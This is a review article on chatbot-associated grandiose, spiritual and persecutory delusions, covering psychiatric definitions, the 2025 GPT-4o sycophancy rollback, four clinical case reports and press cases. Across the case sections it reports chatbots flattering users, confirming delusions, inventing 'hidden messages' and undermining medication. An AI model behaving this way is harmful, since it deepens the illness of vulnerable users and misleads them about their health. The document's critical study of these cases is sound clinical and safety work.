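# Chatbots and grandiose or spiritual delusions, seen through psychiatry's earlier work on technology in delusions

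## Delusions, ideas of reference and how chatbots answer

Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people who, after days or weeks of talking with a chatbot, became convinced that they had a mission to save the world, had awakened a divine being or could speak with the dead. Many of the accounts involve OpenAI's ChatGPT. The press calls this "AI psychosis".

People with psychosis have worked the technology of their day into their delusions for over a century, according to the review *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. Before chatbots, psychiatrists had also studied people who find private messages in public events, and pairs of people who talk each other into a delusion. The dispute is over whether a chatbot's replies strengthen a delusion, and whether they make people ill who would otherwise have stayed well.

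### Psychosis, mania and delusion

The vocabulary comes from two manuals: the American Psychiatric Association's DSM, now in a text revision of its fifth edition (DSM-5-TR), and the World Health Organization's ICD, now in its eleventh revision (ICD-11).

Psychosis is a state of impaired contact with reality, marked by delusions, hallucinations (perceptions of things that are not there) or thinking so disorganised that speech becomes hard to follow. The DSM chapter *Schizophrenia Spectrum and Other Psychotic Disorders* (2023) adds abnormal movement and "negative symptoms", such as flattened emotion, and requires an abnormality in at least one of these five domains. A person can therefore have a psychotic disorder with delusions alone. *Delusional Disorder* (Bourgeois, 2022) describes the diagnosis for such cases as at least a month of delusions without other psychotic symptoms.

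Mania is an episode of elated or irritable mood with unusual energy. Under the DSM-5-TR criteria, which BMJ Best Practice reprints, the mood and the energy must last at least a week, for most of the day and nearly every day, unless the patient goes into hospital sooner. The patient must also show at least three further symptoms, or four if the mood is only irritable. Angst, Ajdacic-Gross and Rössler (2020), in *Bipolar disorders in ICD-11*, list the seven candidates:

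- unusual talkativeness or pressured speech
- flight of ideas
- raised self-esteem or grandiosity
- less need for sleep
- distractibility
- reckless behaviour
- a rise in sexual drive, sociability or goal-directed activity

ICD-11 lists the same seven symptoms but requires only "several", which leaves the count to the clinician. Grandiosity and sleeplessness matter most for the chatbot cases. A manic person may be certain of a world-changing plan and awake all night to type about it. So when somebody writes to a chatbot until dawn about a great discovery, the writing may be a cause of mania, an early sign of it, or both.

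The DSM chapter defines a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in the light of conflicting evidence. *Delusion*, a page in CISMeF, the medical catalogue of Rouen University Hospital, gives the longer ICD-11 definition, in which the belief is demonstrably untrue or not shared by others. Other members of the person's culture or subculture also do not ordinarily accept the belief, so an article of religious faith is not a delusion.

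Hopkins Guides' *Delusions*, a reference work for clinicians, defines these terms strictly. "Fixed" means that the patient is certain and that no argument to the contrary has any effect. Beliefs that a group shares, such as a belief in UFOs, generally do not qualify, and clinicians should hesitate to call a belief delusional when nobody can establish whether it is true. A belief that narrowly misses the definition is an "overvalued idea". The distinction matters for chatbot cases. For example, if a man believes for three weeks that he has made a mathematical breakthrough but drops the belief when a mathematician shows him the error, it is doubtful that he was deluded.

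Psychiatrists sort delusions by kind. In a persecutory delusion, the patient believes that others are conspiring against them or harassing them. In a grandiose one, the patient believes they have some exceptional power, knowledge, identity or mission, and in a referential one, that neutral events carry a message for them. The content of a delusion is its particular story, such as who the persecutors are, what the mission is or where the message appears. A man who thinks the secret police are poisoning his water and a man who thinks a spy agency watches him through a chatbot both have persecutory delusions, but with different content. The manuals do not apply this distinction quite consistently. The DSM chapter lists "religious" as a theme next to "persecutory" and "grandiose", although almost any kind of delusion can have religious content.

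Grandiose and spiritual delusions overlap. CISMeF's *Grandiose delusion* gives the ICD-11 definition of a grandiose delusion as one of inflated worth, power, knowledge or identity, or of a special relationship to a deity or famous person. A spiritual delusion has religious or mystical content. ICD-11 uses the term "religious delusion", and World Of Taxonomy's *Religious delusion* reproduces its test, that other members of the person's religious group do not accept the belief as possible.

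In an invented example, a retired bus driver comes to believe that an angel lives in the chatbot on his phone, that he woke it by asking the right question, and that it has chosen him to end all war. The belief is spiritual because it concerns an angel and his own congregation would reject it. It is also grandiose because it gives him a unique power and a mission. The delusion would be only grandiose if he believed he had found an equation to end all war, and only spiritual if he believed the angel was in everybody's phone and took no interest in him.

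An idea of reference is the impression that a neutral event or message, such as a newsreader's remark or a number plate, is meant for oneself. It becomes a delusion of reference when it is held with fixed conviction. Find-A-Code's *MB26.03 Delusion of reference* gives the ICD-11 definition, which is the belief that nearby events, objects or people have an unusual personal significance, usually negative.

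### How a chatbot produces a reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a vast body of text. The model assigns a probability to each word or part of a word that could come next. The program picks one of the likelier options, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Many chatbots can also search the web or work through intermediate steps before they answer, but the basic process does not check whether a sentence is true. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, point out that the replies can look coherent, empathic or authoritative without real comprehension or verified facts behind them. Engineers call a plausible but invented statement a "hallucination", which is unrelated to the psychiatric symptom.

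A model that only continues text makes a poor conversational partner, so developers train it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that engineers first tune the model on ideal responses written by people or existing models, then use reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model generates responses to a prompt, the engineers' system scores them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a response is correct, helpful or safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals affects how the finished model behaves.

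Training on human approval favours agreement because raters can tell at once whether an answer is pleasant but often cannot tell whether it is true. Someone who has just set out a cherished idea will tend to prefer an answer that praises it. Over many ratings, even a slight preference for praise moves the model towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and praise the user beyond what the facts support. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic responses as ones that exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable without being any better. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite research by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*, in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did, including in potentially harmful scenarios.

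The length of a conversation also matters, because the text that the model continues includes the user's earlier assertions and the chatbot's own replies. After a hundred pages about a secret mission, the model is very likely to produce more about the mission. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues describe the result as a feedback loop in which the chatbot's validation reinforces a belief, the user expresses the belief more firmly, and the firmer statement influences the chatbot's next reply.

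Starting a new conversation used to break the loop, because the model no longer had the earlier text. That changed with memory features, and Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues describe one, introduced by OpenAI in 2025, that let ChatGPT draw on a user's previous conversations. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad increase.

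### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of sycophancy is an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew within days. The company began rolling it out on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI called the withdrawn version "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much weight on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it reported that the model had also, more worryingly, validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

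According to that second account, engineers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

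OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the sycophantic model. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it were positive. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test at that stage measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well to it, even though users' approval had helped to distort its behaviour.

The developer's conclusion is good evidence that training on approval can push a model towards agreement, because the developer could see the training data and the conclusion went against its own interest. It does not show that the update made anybody deluded. The new version was in full use for only a few days, while some of the conversations reporters later described lasted weeks or months.

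### From a 2023 editorial to "AI psychosis"

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, had raised the possibility of chatbot-related delusions well before any of this. He had experimented with ChatGPT after its release in late 2022 and had a gut feeling, as he recalls in Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, that it could be risky for people prone to delusions. In August 2023 he published an editorial in the journal Schizophrenia Bulletin under the title *Will Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots Generate Delusions in Individuals Prone to Psychosis?*

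As Dolan (2025) summarises in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Østergaard based his argument on cognitive dissonance, the strain of holding two conflicting ideas at once. Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, yet the user knows it is a machine. Østergaard thought this strain might set off psychosis in predisposed people, especially when the chatbot also confirmed their far-fetched ideas. He added that the difficulty of knowing how chatbots work left plenty of room for paranoid speculation.

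Østergaard had no verified cases, so he made up examples. In one, somebody stays up all night with a chatbot, comes up with a plan to save the planet by cutting carbon emissions, and emails it to Al Gore, the former US vice-president and climate campaigner. This is a grandiose delusion, and the sleepless night could be a sign of mania. In another, somebody concludes from the wording of a series of answers that the chatbot is sending them a personal message they are not allowed to pass on, which is a delusion of reference.

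In 2025 the press began to report real people whose stories resembled the invented ones. In May Rolling Stone described a teacher whose partner had come to see ChatGPT as a divine mentor. The program's messages gave him titles such as "spiral starchild" and urged him to outgrow his human relationships. In June The New York Times reported on Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who had asked ChatGPT about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a computer simulation. In Dolan's retelling, ChatGPT told Torres he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake them from within. It also encouraged him to give up his medication and assured him that he could fly if he had complete faith. On some days he talked with ChatGPT for up to 16 hours, until he began to see that something was wrong.

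Persecutory beliefs also appeared. In August The Wall Street Journal reported on a case that ended in deaths. A 56-year-old man with a history of mental illness had become convinced, over long exchanges with ChatGPT, that the people around him were conspiring against him.

Østergaard had been hearing from chatbot users, their relatives and journalists since his editorial appeared in 2023. Its monthly views went from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. Dolan links the surge partly to the GPT-4o update, but OpenAI had removed that update before May began, so the newspaper stories are the more likely reason. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), Østergaard called for clinical case reports, interviews with patients and controlled experiments.

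He has said that he is fairly sure chatbots play a causal part, but that his personal opinion is "quite uninteresting" until somebody tests it. He is right to be careful, because people who write in response to a warning are mostly those whose experience fits it, and newspapers look for striking stories. Neither source can show how common such delusions are, or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot. Clinicians have since begun to publish their own cases.

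The label "AI psychosis" spread with press coverage from mid-2025, but it is not a diagnosis. Olisaeloka and colleagues note that it does not map directly onto any existing diagnostic category, and *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) uses it only as a descriptive label. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, objects to the phrase because it implies a direct cause that may not exist. He prefers "AI-associated psychosis". The term "chatbot-associated delusion" is narrower and also neutral about cause. It means a delusion that begins or grows during intensive chatbot use.

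There are four competing views of these cases. The view that gives the technology the smallest role is that chatbots only supply new content for old kinds of delusion. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* partly agrees. It says that chatbots follow radio, television and online platforms into patients' delusions, but that a fluent, responsive system can also seem authoritative or personal, and its replies sometimes encourage a delusion. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* instead links chatbots to ideas of reference, because a program that responds in natural language encourages people to see an intention behind its words. Dohnány and colleagues compare the chatbot to the second person in a shared delusion, whose replies help to build and sustain the belief. Other writers doubt that many of the cases are psychosis at all, because the accounts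 describe many strange beliefs but seldom mention hallucinations or disordered thought.

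## The published cases

Psychiatrists have published detailed reports of only a handful of chatbot-associated delusions. Four reports include enough about the patient's history, drugs and sleep to be compared, and in three of them a psychiatrist also read what the chatbot had written. Newspapers have described many more people, but usually without findings from a medical examination.

### A student in Denmark

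The first patient is a Danish man in his twenties, whose psychiatrists published his case in August 2026. Neither he nor anyone in his family had ever been mentally ill. He had friends, a girlfriend and close relatives, but in 2025 he was under a lot of strain. He was finishing a master's thesis, a near relative was dying, both his parents had just learned that they were seriously ill, and a foot injury kept him from exercising. He took no drugs or medication and drank little. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, which is unusual in mania.

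He had used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. Three months before he entered hospital, he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment. He later said the answer made him feel as though the program knew him, and he started writing to it far more often. Its replies described his ideas as groundbreaking, connected them with events in the news and urged him to keep them from people who did not understand him.

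Over about four weeks, these exchanges led him to believe that he belonged to a secret "resistance movement", which he and ChatGPT called "the Herd" and which went back to a force present at the beginning of the universe. He also believed that he had found a way to predict the stock market and would use it to protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had imposed that April. These delusions were grandiose and partly spiritual. He had a delusion of reference too, believing that politicians were using the media to ask him for help.

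His family first noticed a change eight weeks before the admission, on a trip where he was elated, talkative and sleeping less than usual. He seemed to improve a little, then got worse. He spent two days wandering the grounds of the national parliament until the security service asked him to leave. On the day his family took him to a psychiatric emergency department, he had contacted several prominent politicians, much as Østergaard's invented patient had emailed Al Gore.

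He agreed to enter a closed ward, but that night he became agitated, threw water at a doctor and wanted to leave. The staff detained him and injected him with a sedative, lorazepam, against his will. On the fifth day he went home against their advice. He had a prescription for olanzapine, an antipsychotic, but never took it. Throughout his stay he kept writing to ChatGPT, which kept confirming his beliefs. He later admitted that he was still psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out, so the improvement the staff saw may have been partly an act.

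Three weeks later he had no delusions and knew that he had been psychotic. After three months he had graduated but was fragile and full of self-doubt. After seven months he had no symptoms and was working full time.

The patient had mentioned ChatGPT in the emergency department, but the staff did not pursue it, and nobody at the hospital looked at the conversations. About six months after his discharge, he read an article in the Danish newspaper Weekendavisen, which had looked for Danish cases and found none, and he contacted the journalist. His psychiatrist read the log only after that. The doctors had been weighing a short-lived psychotic disorder against mania, and the log showed such clear grandiosity that they diagnosed a single manic episode with psychotic symptoms.

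### A man in London

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who also had no psychiatric history and no known family history. He was stressed at work, had gambling debts and was still thinking about a parent's death a few years earlier. Unlike the Danish student, he had taken several drugs. At a recreational event, he consumed about ten grams of dried psilocybin mushrooms, some liquid psilocybin, about a gram of ketamine, two lines of cocaine and four beers. He slept about five hours in total over the next six nights.

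He had relied on AI at home and at work for several years and come to trust it. After the event he turned to ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, for what he called "post-psychedelic integration", meaning help making sense of the drug experience. He gave his doctors a transcript that runs from shortly after the drug use to the hours in the emergency department before they detained him.

The man first asked ChatGPT about magic mushrooms and how they might "unleash" his potential. ChatGPT dwelt on the benefits and gave only brief warnings. It praised him more as his claims grew. When he asked whether he had "completed life", it replied that he had "completed Level 1 of Enlightenment" and that his brain was not fried but "finally unboxed". When he asked whether his insights could make him a billionaire, it said he had "a billion-pound brain". It also offered ideas for branding and promoting his message.

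ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, telling him not to leave his job without a plan, to get enough sleep and not to publish an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But it answered badly on the most important question, whether he was ill. When he asked what mania was, ChatGPT explained that it usually involves a loss of insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care". This treated his doubt about his own health as evidence that he was well. But people can ask what mania is while manic, and he was manic when he asked, at about the time he reached the hospital. When he asked why he was there, ChatGPT suggested that his experience was too vast for most people and that "systems react instead of understand". He asked whether its answers were correct, and it assured him that they were.

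By then he believed that he had undergone a spiritual awakening, that his brain had been rewired and perfected, and that scientists should study it because it was linked to AI. His partner and a friend persuaded him to go to hospital after about a week of strange behaviour. The doctors found pressured speech, flight of ideas and fixed grandiose delusions. He denied having hallucinations.

He refused olanzapine in the emergency department, citing the chatbot's advice. The doctors then detained him under section 2 of the Mental Health Act, which allows up to 28 days in hospital for assessment and first treatment. On the ward he accepted a low dose, and the staff kept him off chatbots. Over two weeks his sleep returned to normal and his grandiose ideas faded. At home he described the episode as a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis". He then spent six weeks in a private unit, where he was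 at first hypomanic (mildly manic) and again refused olanzapine. His mood settled anyway, and the delusions did not come back. Afterwards he stayed off psychedelics and cut down on chatbots.

Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause. The transcript begins after he took them, so it doesn't show what he believed beforehand. It contains no requests for flattery or for particular kinds of answers, but the doctors could not see his other chats and do not rule out that he made such requests there.

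### A bereaved woman in California

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who worked in medicine and had diagnoses of depression, generalised anxiety disorder and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had no history of mania or psychosis, though she said she had long been prone to "magical thinking". Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier.

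She knew how language models worked from school and from her job, but she had never used a chatbot. She started using one after a stretch on call that left her with what the report calls a "36-hour sleep deficit". At first she gave GPT-4o various tasks, some of them mundane, and asked it to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself that she was "supposed to find". She stayed up another night with the program, fed it details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy" to unlock more.

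ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that nobody could download his whole consciousness. It then listed traces he had left online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were starting to appear and that she could use them to build an AI that sounded like him. As she became more certain that he was waiting for her somewhere, it told her that she was not crazy and that the door had not locked: "It's just waiting for you to knock again in the right rhythm."

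A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and disorganised, with pressured speech and flight of ideas. She believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. The doctors stopped the stimulant, reduced the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. The delusions went away on the third, cariprazine, and she left after a week. The diagnosis was "unspecified psychosis", with bipolar disorder still to be ruled out.

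Her outpatient psychiatrist later stopped the cariprazine and restarted the antidepressant and the stimulant. She went back to ChatGPT, named it Alfred after Batman's butler, asked it for therapy and talked to it at length about a budding relationship. By then it was running GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Three months after the first episode, after sleeping poorly while travelling by air, she relapsed. She again believed that she was in touch with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was "phishing" her and taking over her phone. She went back on cariprazine and left hospital after three days without persistent delusions. She planned to use ChatGPT only for work.

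Pierre and colleagues write that ChatGPT did little to encourage the second set of delusions. The relapse is therefore hard to explain by flattery alone. This is weaker evidence about the first episode, because the chat log shows that ChatGPT did encourage those delusions.

### A freelance worker in New Hampshire

*Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025), by two psychiatrists at Dartmouth-Hitchcock Medical Center in New Hampshire, describes a 41-year-old man seen in an emergency department. He had a history of anxiety and is the only one of the four patients who had been psychotic before. Doctors had attributed that episode to anabolic steroids and cannabis. His father said that he was using cannabis, testosterone and human growth hormone, and laboratory tests supported at least part of this. He had recently quarrelled with his parents, and he was sleeping very little because he was working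 longer and longer hours with AI.

His freelance work included writing about what he called AI "quantum research". His topics ranged from "ritual thermodynamics" to the use of memes as weapons. He used AI tools to answer questions, compile data and generate symbols, one of which reminded him of a symbol from his childhood. Caldwell and Ho do not name the tools or quote their replies.

After the quarrel he went to a hotel, where he felt that "unseen forces" were targeting him because of his discoveries, and he called the police. In the emergency department his speech wandered and he seemed disorganised. Caldwell and Ho identify delusions of persecution (the forces), reference (the symbol) and grandeur (his belief that he was a pioneer of quantum research). They could not tell whether he had also had auditory hallucinations. He declined admission and, because he posed no imminent danger, did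 not meet the state's criteria for detention. He went home the next day, and the report contains no follow-up.

Caldwell and Ho think AI probably made the man worse because he felt he had to spend ever longer hours using it and lost sleep. Their explanation doesn't involve flattery, and a video game or a day-trading account could have had the same effect.

### The four cases side by side

| Patient | Earlier illness | Drugs | Sleep | Order of events | Did a clinician read the log? |
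|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish man, twenties | None | None; a little alcohol | About 8 hours a night; less on one trip | Diary upload and heavy use; elation about a month later; hospital after three months | Yes, in full, but months after discharge |
| London man, thirties | None | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine, alcohol | About 5 hours in six nights | Drugs; then sleeplessness and heavy use together; hospital after about a week | Yes, one transcript; other chats may exist |
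| Californian woman, 26 | Depression, anxiety, ADHD; no psychosis | Prescribed stimulant and antidepressant | 36-hour deficit, then another sleepless night | Lost sleep; first chatbot use; hospital within hours of the second sleepless night | Yes, for the weeks or days before the first admission |
| New Hampshire man, 41 | Psychosis from drugs; anxiety | Cannabis, testosterone, growth hormone | Very little | Longer hours with AI and less sleep; quarrel; fear and a call to the police. Start of drug use not stated | No reading reported |

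Three of the four patients had lost a lot of sleep and had taken drugs or medicines that can bring on psychosis or mania. The Danish student is the exception, so his case matters most to the question of whether a chatbot can make a healthy person ill. He and his psychiatrists believe that the chatbot made him ill. But he was under heavy strain and at an age when mania often first appears, so his case alone cannot settle the question.

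The sequence is also clearest in his case. According to the dates in the report, he uploaded his diary about a month before anyone saw him elated, whereas drug use came first in the London case and lost sleep in the California case. Even so, he may already have been changing in ways his family had not noticed, since he gave a computer program 200 pages of his diary and asked it to assess him.

In both the London and Californian logs, ChatGPT also rejected the most literal version of a belief and then supplied a milder one that left the user's hopes intact. It told the woman that she could not have her brother's consciousness but could build something that talked like him. It told the London man that he had not literally created a parallel universe but had changed his perception so much that reality felt "upgraded". Searching these logs for outright endorsement would miss some of what happened,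 and they also contain several warnings. A person in an ordinary state of mind might take such replies as a polite no, but neither of these patients did.

### Cases from the press

The largest collection of cases comes from news stories. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London who co-wrote the London report, and his colleagues searched articles from April to June 2025 for detailed accounts and found 17 (Sapatkin, 2025, *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis*). They posted the analysis as a preprint that summer. The journal version, published in The Lancet Psychiatry in 2026, covers 20 cases, all from the media (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026, *Characterizing the spiral*). A conference abstract from the same group gives the number as about 15 (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026, *Delusions by design?*). These are versions of one project, so adding the figures together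 would count the same people two or three times.

Morrin's group found three recurring themes. In the first, people believe they have had a spiritual awakening, have a messianic mission or have uncovered a hidden truth about reality. In the second, they believe the chatbot is conscious or divine. In the third, they mistake the chatbot's affectionate replies for the love of a real partner.

The examples in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, which draws on the group's list, show how easily the first two themes overlap. Some users believed they had to rescue the planet from climate change through a "New Enlightenment" written jointly with a chatbot. Another received the title "spark bearer" for bringing an AI persona called Lumina to life. The second belief concerns the chatbot's nature, but it also gives the believer a special role. For the third theme, Augustin and colleagues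 describe a user of Google's Gemini who regarded a persona named Xia as his romantic partner. When he wrote in a panic that he could not reach her, the chatbot replied as Xia that he had reached her.

*Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* adds a fourth theme from the same list, persecution and conspiracy. In one of the best-documented persecutory cases, a man asked ChatGPT to check a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. Augustin and colleagues recount that ChatGPT told him he had a good eye and claimed to find references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. When his mother was later angry that he had switched off their shared printer, ChatGPT suggested that she was reacting like someone protecting a surveillance device. These replies agreed with his suspicions and also supplied new evidence for them.

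Two further cases are closer to the spiritual theme. *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus* (Prada, 2026) reports on a Californian who is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions during a manic episode that ended in a suicide attempt. If the account is accurate, the belief was both spiritual and grandiose, and it occurred during a manic episode, as in the Danish and London cases. But the account comes from a lawsuit, and a plaintiff has good reason to stress what the program did and play down other factors.

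The other is "Allyson", a 29-year-old mother of two and one of five reported cases that Jutla and colleagues retell. She began by asking ChatGPT for advice about her marriage and ended up believing in interdimensional "Guardians". Her belief is harder to classify because many people believe in spirit guides without being ill. Before calling it a delusion, a clinician would want to know how firmly she held it and whether anyone around her shared it.

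Her path from a practical question to a cosmic one is common in the press cases. Sapatkin describes how everyday help builds trust, the questions become personal or philosophical, and a fixation follows. The Danish student fits this pattern well. The Californian woman went from chores to her dead brother much faster, and the London man was asking about mushrooms and his potential from the start. In a blog response to the Lancet Psychiatry paper (*We Build Around It*), valethrum counts a drift from practical use in at least nine of the 20 cases and grandiosity in 15. The writer belongs to a community that defends close relationships with AI, so had little reason to inflate either number.

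### Delusions without hallucinations

Morrin told Scientific American, in *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that the cases reported in the press showed clear delusions but none of the hallucinations or disordered thoughts that would suggest a chronic psychotic disorder such as schizophrenia. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, similarly describe the emerging cases as centred on delusions and often grandiose or manic. Both groups therefore prefer the term "AI-associated delusions" to "AI psychosis".

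None of the four clinical reports establishes that the patient was hallucinating. The London man denied it, the Danish and Californian reports describe no hallucinations, and the New Hampshire man's doctors were unsure. Three of the four patients, however, had disorganised speech or behaviour. The Californian woman was disorganised when she reached hospital, the New Hampshire man could not keep to the point, and the London man's speech was rapid and hard to follow. These signs are common in mania and during intoxication, so they do not point to schizophrenia, but they suggest that the press accounts make the illness look less disorganised than it was.

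The likely reason is that reporters rely on chat logs and relatives' accounts. A chat log preserves a belief in the user's own words, but it records a hallucinated voice only if the user mentions it. Relatives remember a mission to save the world better than how the person's sentences were put together. Morrin carefully qualified his group's finding, telling the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology that the group saw only delusions "from what was reported anecdotally". *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* is less cautious, suggesting that social withdrawal and loss of motivation in the press cases may be negative symptoms like those of schizophrenia. This interpretation is weak, because someone who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day has withdrawn from other people but may be highly motivated.

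### How a case gets into print

Newspapers prefer striking stories, so they tend to cover people with an unusual belief, a long chat log and a bad outcome. Reporters also need someone willing to talk, which favours people who have recovered enough to be interviewed, or whose families or lawyers speak for them. A user who spends two weeks convinced that a chatbot has a soul and then loses interest would not make the news, and neither would a man with long-standing schizophrenia who starts to include ChatGPT among the things he believes are spying on him.

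The claim that somebody had no history of mental illness also makes a story more alarming, and reporters can rarely check it. Augustin and colleagues cite a press case of a 47-year-old man with no previous illness who spent over 300 hours with a chatbot. He may well have been healthy, but Pierre and colleagues list what a careful clinical interview might find in such people, including mild or undiagnosed mood disorders, lost sleep, recent trauma, cannabis, prescription stimulants, caffeine, and a long-standing interest in the paranormal. A newspaper could truthfully have described their own patient as a medical professional who understood language models and had never been psychotic, and its readers would not have known that she was taking methylphenidate and had gone 36 hours without sleep.

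Case reports contain better medical information but have a different bias. They cover people who became ill enough to reach a hospital, met a doctor interested in chatbots, and did not object to publication. People who are still deluded, or who still regard the chatbot as a prophet, are less likely to hand over their logs, so the published patients probably recovered better than most. Journals also favor novel cases. Pierre and colleagues, Shah and Morrin, and Caldwell and Ho all present their cases as the first of some kind or among the first. Later reports of manic patients who used chatbots will be harder to publish, even if those patients are representative.

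Clinicians also miss cases. The Danish student told the emergency staff about ChatGPT, but they left it out of his records. If he had not come across a newspaper article half a year later, those records would have described a psychosis that followed family illness and a hard thesis. Nobody knows how many other records omit a chatbot in this way. Clinicians can also make the opposite error, because a psychiatrist who has read about "AI psychosis" may now single out the chatbot from among five or six possible triggers.

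All three logs that psychiatrists read came from ChatGPT, and at least two of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which OpenAI has admitted was too agreeable at one point. These logs are poor evidence about other companies' chatbots or later models. The London man eventually tried the same prompt on a different language model and got a reply suggesting that he speak to a doctor.

Milder cases are rarely published. Nicholls and colleagues suspect that the severe ones are the visible end of a wider range, which includes people who become preoccupied with an idea and feel they have discovered something, without losing touch with reality. They point to online "spiral" networks, estimated to have thousands of participants, who discuss consciousness and spiritual awakening with chatbots and treat the replies as revelation. *Playing with the dials of belief* (2026) assumes that outright delusions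 are infrequent, but calls this judgement provisional because no epidemiological studies have yet measured how often they occur.

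## The view that chatbots only give old delusions new content

Deluded patients have always drawn on the world around them. Under the principle psychiatrists call pathoplasticity, culture shapes what a delusion is about, while its basic kind stays the same. This suggests that the Danish student would have become manic in 2025 with or without ChatGPT, and that in 1935 he would have believed his mission came over the radio. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* describes the chatbot cases as "a contemporary presentation of familiar psychopathology".

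Chatbots are now among the many things people have delusions about. But the view also implies that the same people would have fallen ill anyway, with the same kind of delusion, and that is harder to establish.

### The air loom and the influencing machine

In January 1797 James Tilly Matthews entered Bethlem Hospital, the London asylum known as Bedlam. He believed that a gang of four men and three women, in a room near London Wall, was attacking him with a machine called the air loom. The case is famous because Haslam, the hospital's apothecary, described it in a short book, *Illustrations of Madness* (1810).

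Matthews believed that the air loom ran on gases and "magnetic fluid", which interested both serious chemists and fashionable healers at the time. The gang worked it from something like a piano keyboard and could reach a victim through walls at several hundred feet. In "kiteing", they lifted an idea into his brain and kept it floating there for hours, and he knew throughout that the thought was not his own. In "lobster-cracking", they squeezed the magnetic atmosphere around him to stop his circulation. He also believed that similar gangs near Parliament and the Admiralty were reading ministers' minds for the French.

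Apart from the gases, a present-day psychiatrist would recognise most of this. A patient who says that a microchip is putting thoughts into his head has much the same complaint. The details came from Matthews's life, since Britain was at war with France and he had spent several years in detention in Paris. Haslam was writing against two doctors who had sworn that Matthews was sane, so he had a reason to pick the strangest material. But he also copied long passages from Matthews's manuscript and printed Matthews's drawing of the machine.

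A century later, such machines were common enough for Victor Tausk, a psychoanalyst in Vienna, to describe them in general terms. *The Origin of the Influencing Machine in Schizophrenia* (Tausk, 1919) lists their usual parts as boxes, cranks, levers, wheels, buttons, wires and batteries. His patients said the machine showed them pictures, put thoughts into their heads or took thoughts out, moved their bodies, and caused rashes, abscesses and sensations they could not describe. They explained it with whatever physics they knew, and their explanations became more modern as popular science spread.

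Tausk also proposed that the delusion develops in stages. He noticed that many patients first complain only that something has changed, and that their thoughts, limbs or faces feel foreign. Some later blame enemies who use hypnosis or telepathy. The belief in a machine comes last, as an explanation for a change the patient already feels. Tausk admitted that he had never watched the whole sequence in one person.

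If he was right, the illness comes first and patients explain it with whatever technology is available. This is about the best argument for the pathoplasticity view. The London and Californian cases fit this order reasonably well, because the drugs and the lost sleep came before the chatbot, but the Danish student's case fits it badly.

### A century of hospital records

Famous cases reveal little about patients in general, because people chose them for their strangeness. Counting delusions in a random sample of old hospital records is better. Škodlar, Dernovšek and Kocmur (2008) did this in *Psychopathology of Schizophrenia in Ljubljana (Slovenia) From 1881 To 2000*, using the records of 120 people on their first admission for schizophrenia, ten from each decade according to Mind Hacks' *In the age of paranoia, my MTV wants me* (2008). Delusions of outside control and delusions with technical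 themes became more common after radio spread through Slovenia in the 1920s and television in the 1950s.

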